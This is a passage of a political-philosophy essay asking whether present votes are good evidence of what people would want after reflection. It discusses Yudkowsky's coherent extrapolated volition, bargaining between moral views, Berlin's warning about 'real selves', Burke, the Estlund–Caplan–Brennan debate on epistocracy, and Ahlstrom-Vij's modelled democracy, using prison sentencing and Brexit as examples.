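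People might not agree even if moral realism is true. Forethought argues that the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird. If believing a moral truth automatically motivated people to act on it, they might avoid learning one that would require large sacrifices. If belief didn't motivate them, they might learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who think they should give more to charity but don't. A majority could then vote against something most of them believed was right.

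Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes the more hopeful possibility that there are facts about which preferences one should have and that advanced species tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings would end up with similar preferences. *science informed normativity* treats realism and anti-realism as two ends of a spectrum, with values that start very close together ending up far apart at the anti-realist end. At the realist end, values that start far apart become very similar, perhaps because they turn out to refer to different aspects of the same thing.

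For an anti-realist, agreement would show only that people want the same thing. That may be enough for the outgrowing view, which is about what people would want, not what is right. An anti-realist could accept that everyone would come to oppose long prison sentences, and that present votes are therefore a poor guide to what they would want, without thinking that such sentences are wrong in some further sense.

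Anti-realists can also expect people to agree about some things without a moral truth to guide them, because people have similar bodies and needs, and nearly all of them have to live with others. A libertarian and a socialist who want very different societies can both work out that they need rules against theft and violence, and a fair way to decide who has broken them. But their shared needs are much less likely to lead them to the same prison sentence for a thief. So partial agreement is more plausible than complete agreement or complete disagreement.

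Anti-realists can accept the rest of the disagreement, too. According to the working draft on convergence, Sobel doubts that people's idealised desires would converge but still defends a theory that bases value on them. On such a theory, the burgled man and his neighbour can each have an informed preference about sentencing, and each vote can be good evidence of that voter's preference, though nobody can combine the two preferences into what humanity wants.

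### When people still disagree

One way to deal with lasting disagreement is to act only where people's wishes overlap, as Yudkowsky wants CEV to do. In Arbital's example, an AI should stop a machine from killing everyone to make paperclips, but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

Present votes can help us find likely areas of overlap. A policy that wins large majorities among supporters of every party, and keeps them after people have studied it, is much more likely to be one than a policy that wins 52% of a divided electorate. But acting only on the overlap can favour one side. If half the voters want two-year sentences for burglary and the other half want four, everyone agrees that burglars should serve at least two years. A government that enforced only this agreement would give the first half exactly what they wanted.

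Another possibility is to leave options open, as Yudkowsky would where reflection could lead to several stable views. Voters can do something similar by avoiding irreversible decisions, or by passing laws that expire after five years unless renewed. A present vote then only has to be a good enough guide for five years. But even a temporary law has permanent effects on some people. If voters decide in the fifth year that four-year prison sentences should have been two, they can't give back the extra two years a prisoner has already served.

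People who will never agree can also bargain. Will MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could control the Earth while the utilitarians spread to distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want.

Voters could make similar trades over policies on Earth. Suppose 60% of the electorate would, on reflection, strongly want a compensation fund for burglary victims and mildly oppose shorter sentences. The other 40% would strongly want shorter sentences and mildly oppose the fund. In the table, each group gains 8 points from a change it wants and loses 2 from one it opposes.

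| | The 60% | The 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| The majority decides each question | 8 | −2 |
| They trade, and both changes happen | 6 | 6 |

If nothing can change unless both groups agree, both gain from the trade. But if the majority can decide each question separately, the 60% do better without the trade. Whether people compromise therefore depends on what happens if they don't, as Forethought also points out. The essay adds that majorities can ban things that only a minority values highly, even if allowing them would do the majority little harm.

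People with similar values can find it especially hard to trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Likewise, two voters who care only about the length of burglary sentences can agree on a length in between, but they have nothing else to trade.

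Bargaining also lets people make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract money from someone who does. Arbital describes an extreme version, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out in a scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for bargaining between competing moral views. If the parties can't agree, the scheme gives complete power to one of them at random. Suppose 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If talks fail, the others have a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, for an expected result of −0.01. They would do slightly better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell.

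People could also avoid bargaining by living under different rules. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a separate CEV for each community, much as states or cantons can set different prison sentences. Yudkowsky had considered giving every individual their own wish, but he didn't want to start there. A collective procedure could later let individuals go their own way, but he thought separate individuals couldn't go back and redesign the rules between them. Separate rules also don't help people whom others make decisions for. A child doesn't choose which community to grow up in, and a burglary victim in one canton may want a say in how long the next canton imprisons the man who burgled her.

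If people are going to bargain, present votes could help decide how much influence each view gets. Normal ballots are poorly suited to this because they don't show what people would give up to get their way. Bostrom's scheme gives each view a limited amount of influence, which it can concentrate on the decisions that matter most to it. Voters could do the same if each had ten points to divide between several referendums. If 60 people put one point each on longer sentences and 10 people put nine points each against them, longer sentences would lose 60 to 90, as in the earlier example. The limit would discourage exaggeration, because anyone who put nine points on burglary would have only one left for everything else. But the points would still measure how strongly people feel now. The burgled man might put nine points on longer sentences in the week after the burglary, and only one a year later.

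## Whether anyone may act on what voters would want

Suppose voters choose longer prison sentences by 52% to 48%, and excellent research shows that 60% of the same voters would choose shorter ones after a year of study and calm thought. A minister who relied on that research to shorten sentences would also have to explain why the voters' hypothetical choice should replace their actual one, and why she should be the person to replace it.

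### Real selves

She might answer that the voters really want shorter sentences. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) describes how this answer can turn into an excuse for tyranny. Berlin accepts that coercion is sometimes justified, for the sake of public health for example, when a person is ignorant of what is good for him and might not resist if he were wiser. But the person coercing him may go on to claim that he has a "real" self, which already wants what he is resisting. His protests then no longer matter, because only his ignorant self is protesting, and he is supposedly not being coerced at all.

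Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. A minister who overrules the voters but claims to be carrying out their wishes seems to have nothing to defend. If she admitted to overruling them, she would have to justify it, and they would know what they had lost. Berlin similarly argues that giving up some freedom for the sake of justice may be right, but that calling the result a higher kind of freedom hides the loss of freedom.

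Yudkowsky also contradicts a person's stated choice when he claims that Fred, who has asked for box A, wants box B. This does little harm because Fred would say himself that he wants the diamond, and he can look in the boxes to see where it is. A voter who has heard the case for two-year sentences and still wants four can't check what his wiser self would think. The minister can't check either, so her claim to speak for him depends entirely on her theory of how he would change.

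### The member for Bristol

A politician can go against voters' opinions without claiming to know their real selves. In 1774 the newly elected Edmund Burke told his constituents that he would not take instructions from them. His *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* says that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative also owes them "his judgment" and betrays them if he gives it up to please them. Burke argued that voters who send instructions decide before the discussion, perhaps three hundred miles away from it, without hearing the arguments that members of Parliament hear. He also thought that Parliament should serve the whole nation, even when Bristol wanted something else.

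Burke's argument is partly about evidence, since a debate may change an opinion formed before it. But his authority came from the voters who had elected him. His argument therefore supports a member of parliament who opposes longer prison sentences when the polls favour them. It gives much less support to a government that promises to obey a referendum and then ignores the result.

Voters could also act on their disagreement. Burke went against his constituents on several issues, including trade with Ireland, and he may well have been right, but by 1780 he was so unpopular in Bristol that he withdrew from the election. Bristol's voters could stop him from representing them, but he stayed in Parliament until 1794 because his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat.

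### Knowing better

The minister might drop any claim about what voters want and say only that she understands sentencing better than they do. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the mistake the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, can know that her neighbour should stop smoking and still have no right to lock up his cigarettes.

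In *On Bosses* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan, Estlund says that a boss's power can be justified, but not by "because I know best". He thinks expertise can justify power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. In the same debate, he argues that if graduates had extra votes because they know more, some reasonable citizens could doubt, perhaps mistakenly, that graduates would rule better, because other things that tend to go with higher education, such as greater wealth, might bias them.

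On these terms, a claim to greater maturity would be even harder to accept than a claim to expertise in economics. Economists can point to examinations and forecasts, but someone who says he has outgrown the wish to punish burglars has no credential that a burglary victim would recognise.

Caplan (2006), in *The Bossy Majority*, answers that voters boss people too. A panel of economists that stops the majority from imposing a tariff protects consumers from the majority's interference. Caplan thinks that if ordering people about is arrogant when you know better, it is more arrogant when you don't. Elsewhere in the Cato Unbound debate, he says he would let a man ruin his own life even if he, Caplan, knew for certain what was best for the man. But a majority that votes for price controls on petrol imposes its mistake on everyone. Prison sentences are an even clearer case, because a voter who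 is wrong about deterrence may deprive a stranger of two years of freedom.

Estlund agrees that majority rule also needs a justification. He thinks it has one because, unlike rule by experts, it doesn't require people to accept a disputed claim that some of them know best. Caplan finds this argument close to circular. Mulligan (2015), in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, objects that Estlund's standard would rule out every plausible system, including democracy, since reasonable people can doubt that a majority will decide well.

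Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that people subject to political power have a right to have it exercised competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He would allow only sufficiently competent citizens to vote, a system he calls moderate *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. He concedes that this system seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but thinks it is less unjust than letting everyone vote.

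Brennan can argue that incompetence might take away a right to rule without claiming that knowledge gives anyone that right. A surgeon who turns up drunk loses the right to operate without a sober visitor gaining it. But whoever decides which voters are too incompetent has a great deal of power. Estlund's question then applies to the person who writes the test. Caplan and Brennan give good reasons to worry about people harmed by bad votes, but they don't show that testing voters would make those people safer.

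### Yudkowsky's limits and his exception

Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, so the minister could not shorten prison sentences in the name of voters who still disagree with her.

Yudkowsky also strongly disliked the idea of weighting people's wishes by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He was replying to a reader who suggested that a rare individual or group might already want what most people would want if they were wise enough. If programmers used their own definition of wisdom to choose the leaders, he said, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He would rather extrapolate everyone, because even the best people alive might not be good enough without extrapolation, and if they need it, there is no reason to leave the others out.

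Yudkowsky's own rules about coherence come close to what he rejects, since they give more weight to people with a settled philosophy and less to muddled opposition. A voter who has never thought much about prison could easily count for less than a professor of ethics. But Yudkowsky would measure how muddled people are only after improving everyone's knowledge and thinking, which is fairer than an exam taken today.

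He limits what people may do because they judge others' wishes poorly and have an urge to interfere. A machine might have neither fault, so his exception for a genie or a machine is consistent with those reasons.

But people would build the machine, define what counts as growing up, and decide whether it worked. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and admits that their choices could have enormous effects. Their fallibility would matter less in each decision about Fred than in the choice of a procedure that makes all the decisions. He therefore wants the machine to stop, visibly and safely, if it can't predict humanity's wishes well enough. Until it starts running permanently, he would let the programmers turn it off but not adjust the results to suit themselves.

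If the limit rests on Fred's right to decide, rather than on other people's mistakes, the exception is much harder to defend, because a perfect predictor could violate that right as easily as a bad one. The genie story doesn't help much, because Fred has no right to the genie's help, and a genie that refuses a dangerous wish leaves him as free as before. A machine that changed the world to suit everyone's extrapolated wishes would do more than refuse requests. Yudkowsky would prefer it to provide "emergency first aid" and a few background rules, and to leave people to run their own lives. He says it would have "no moral authority", so nobody would have to agree with it, but they would still be subject to what it did.

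### A simulated electorate

A less ambitious proposal would change only how officials turn votes into results. In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) proposes deciding elections by the informed-electorate method. Interviewers would ask all voters about their political preferences, backgrounds and knowledge of some political facts, and officials would count the estimated informed vote instead of the actual one. He thinks this *modelled democracy* could deal with ignorance without taking anyone's vote away, because everyone would still take part. He suggests investigating the idea but doesn't propose adopting it soon.

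Such a system might sometimes change who governs. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations of how past elections would have gone if voters had been fully informed. The winner stayed the same in all six American presidential elections that Bartels studied, but the outcome would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

His main example is the 2016 referendum on the European Union. Among the people in his survey data, 49.4% of those who had voted chose Remain. He ran three versions of the model, which held different things about the voters constant while raising their knowledge:

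| Held constant | Estimated informed vote for Remain |
|---|---|
| Background, such as age, income and education | 55.7% |
| Background, party and union membership | 54.5% |
| All of these and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% |

If people disagree about which version to use, Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging all the reasonable ones. He doesn't say who would decide which ones are reasonable, and in a close vote that person could decide the result. Suppose only 45.5% had voted Remain, and the three versions added the same number of points as before. The estimates would be 51.8%, 50.6% and 48%, with an average of 50.1%, so Remain would win. If that person accepted a fourth version that also gave 48%, the average would fall to 49.6%, and Leave would win.

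These choices are only partly technical. The measure of authoritarian attitudes included opinions on whether lawbreakers deserve stiffer sentences. Holding those opinions constant when modelling a referendum on sentencing would mean assuming that learning about politics could never change them. Leaving them out could mean attributing to the burgled man the opinions of better-informed people who had never shared his view of what criminals deserve. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave such attitudes out because he thinks knowledge can affect whether people develop them. The burgled man might reply that his opinion on sentencing is what he wanted to vote on.

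The political scientist Arthur Lupia has complained that the questions in knowledge tests reflect the worldview of a few academics, journalists and political insiders. In *Political Knowledge*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2023) replies that a question can help to detect knowledge without being important in itself, much as a symptom can help to detect a disease. Knowing that the House of Commons has more than 100 members doesn't in itself make anyone vote better, but people who follow politics usually know it.

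That works in a survey, where nobody gains by cheating. In an election, parties would start teaching their supporters the answers. Suppose ten tenants get full marks and five of them support the Blue party. A simple model would predict that half of all tenants would vote Blue if they were informed. If the party then coached ten more supporters to full marks, 15 of the 20 top scorers would be Blue, and the prediction would rise to 75%, even though no tenant had changed their mind or learned anything about housing.

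Estlund's worry about hidden biases applies here too, because the best-informed tenants may differ from the others in ways that nobody measured. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that we can't demand certainty, since ordinary elections also misrepresent people through low turnout, badly drawn districts and technical faults. But rival parties can watch a recount of an ordinary election, which is impossible for the votes a fully informed electorate would have cast. The closest thing to a recount would be to pay a random sample of voters to study politics for a year, then compare their votes with the model's predictions for them. Without regular checks, people could use a bad model to choose governments for decades.

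### Whose preferences the model finds

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that informed preferences are people's real preferences, so the modelled result would still be rule by the people. Suppose a man supports a cut in immigration only because he wrongly thinks it will help the economy. If he learned the truth and someone asked whether he had really wanted the cut, he would say no. He would also regret his vote in a way he wouldn't regret a stranger's, because he had acted against his own preference.

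This is a fair description of that man, but a model can't identify him. It gives a probability for people with his background. Some of them wanted less immigration for other reasons and would feel no regret. Telling them that the result expressed their real preferences would be the impersonation Berlin warned against.

Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that the system would not be paternalistic, because votes affect other people. If so, we may have a reason to overrule a vote that would harm someone, but the voter's wishes would still be the ones he expressed.

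He does take seriously the worry that people might not accept the results. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to obey decisions they dislike if they feel that someone has listened to them, and Ahlstrom-Vij thinks a long interview would make them feel heard more than a ballot paper does. He may be right, but a man who spends an hour explaining why he wants longer prison sentences, and then learns that the model gave him a 60% chance of voting the other way, may feel less heard than if he had lost an ordinary vote.

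### Oracles and assemblies

Brennan briefly mentions a similar system in *Against Democracy* (2016), which he calls "government by simulated oracle", where a government would defer to the simulation's answer. He classes it as a form of epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij calls this a mistake, since nobody loses the vote. But Brennan's classification has some merit, because although everyone supplies information, the people with high scores largely determine how the model treats everyone else in their group.

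Ahlstrom-Vij notes that Brennan doesn't spell the system out, so it is unclear who would build the oracle or notice if it was wrong. A government that used a simulated oracle would at least have to publish the data and the code, so that its opponents could change an assumption and see whether the answer changed, rather than having to trust the answer as an oracle's visitors did.

An advisory citizens' assembly has the advantage that its members are real people who can explain how they reached their conclusions. Its weakness is the briefing. The government usually sets the question and the organisers choose the experts, so they could leave out one side's best argument without lying. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by having people with opposing views check the material. A government could go further and hold two assemblies, with each side briefing one. If both reached the same conclusion,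 the briefing probably wasn't responsible for it.

Voters can also reject an assembly's advice, as they eventually did in British Columbia. They would lose this protection under the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra's proposal for an *enfranchisement lottery*. Before each election, a lottery would choose some citizens, and only those who then completed a preparatory course in small groups could vote. If the course misled them, other citizens could not outvote them.

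Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that a few days of good information can make people well informed, because they also need background knowledge and habits of thought that take longer to acquire. This is a reason to let an assembly work for months, as British Columbia's did, and still to treat its conclusions as advice, since even a year may not be enough.

### What people say they would accept

People might be willing to accept decisions based on reflection even when those decisions go against them. In 2022, researchers surveyed about 1,000 Americans from an online labour platform on this question. The sample was not nationally representative, though the researchers used attention checks and had tested earlier versions of the wording.

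The participants gave their views on eight moral questions, including abortion, eating meat and closing borders. They disagreed strongly, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change a given view within ten years. New facts often seemed to make no difference. Most of those who didn't think early abortion was immoral said they wouldn't change their minds even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious.

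The researchers then asked whether a good social policy is one that comes from an elected body, a team of experts, a debate between well-meaning experts or very long thought. They also asked about policies that maximise happiness, that most people consent to, or that the participant's friends and family agree with. Participants answered first with no setting specified, and then for a future society in which everyone is cleverer than anyone alive today, better educated than a professor, and determined to find the best solution. Finally, they were asked to suppose that each method in this society had led to a result that conflicted with their own moral view, first in general and then on abortion.

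Participants agreed less with a method when its result went against them, and even less when the subject was abortion. On average, they still agreed more than they disagreed with every method except asking friends and family. Democracy was the most popular choice overall.

This is only mild evidence that people would accept such a result. The researchers point out that survey participants tend to agree with whatever they are asked, and people lose nothing by accepting an imaginary defeat. Participants also tended to expect each method to favour their own view, although people on opposite sides of the abortion question can't all be right about that. Those who expected this most were somewhat keener on the method.

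The imaginary society also has no dishonest officials or badly chosen briefings, which are the main dangers in a real one. A woman who opposes abortion might believe that the wise people in that society would make good laws, even if they disagreed with her. She could still refuse to let her present government act on its guess about what they would decide.

### What else votes do

Even if votes are poor evidence of what people would want on reflection, an election still treats voters as equals. A tenant who knows little about politics has the same vote as a professor. Taking it away would insult him, even if the professor chose better laws, because it would imply that his fellow citizens needn't persuade him. Berlin points out that who governs me and how much they interfere with me are different questions. A simulated electorate might interfere with people less than a real one does, but those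 people would have lost their share in governing themselves.

Equality can't be the whole case for voting, though. A coin toss between two sentencing laws would also favour nobody, and few people would want to choose laws that way. We count votes partly because we think they have some connection with what is good for people or what they want. Estlund argues that defenders of democracy can't easily avoid having to show that it makes at least adequate decisions, compared with paternalistic rule by people who know more. So the less we can learn about these things from votes, the weaker the case for counting them, even if everyone has exactly one vote.

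Elections can remove bad rulers on much weaker evidence. Suppose half of all new governments are good and half are bad, and voters can only slightly tell them apart. At each election, they have a 60% chance of removing a bad government and a 40% chance of removing a good one. Bad governments then last 1.7 terms on average and good ones 2.5, so the country has a good government 60% of the time. If voters chose at random, that share would fall to 50%, but a bad government would still have only about a 3% chance of surviving five elections. A ruler who answered only to a simulation might last much longer, especially if he had appointed the people who ran it.

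Voting can also help a society learn. Yudkowsky lists letting Fred open the wrong box as one way to help him, so that he chooses more carefully next time. He also says that if he disagreed with what humanity's extrapolated wishes produced, he would still need to make his own decisions, "so that someday I can grow up and vote". If people mature partly by making choices and living with the results, a government that always corrected their choices might keep them from growing up.

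Brexit shows a benefit and a drawback of letting voters learn from the results of their choices. Most Leave voters came to feel that it had not met their hopes. If a model had decided the referendum for Remain, many of them would probably still believe that leaving would have made Britain richer, and they would have had good reason to feel cheated. But Remain voters had to bear the consequences of leaving too, which is Caplan's complaint about majorities. Voters also learn much less from a law whose effects take years to appear.

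Voters who come to regret an irreversible decision cannot undo it, and such decisions most concern people who hold the outgrowing view. A constitution could require any irreversible change to pass two votes, several years apart. The second vote would still be imperfect evidence of what people would want if they grew up, but voters would have had some time to change their minds and could say so themselves.
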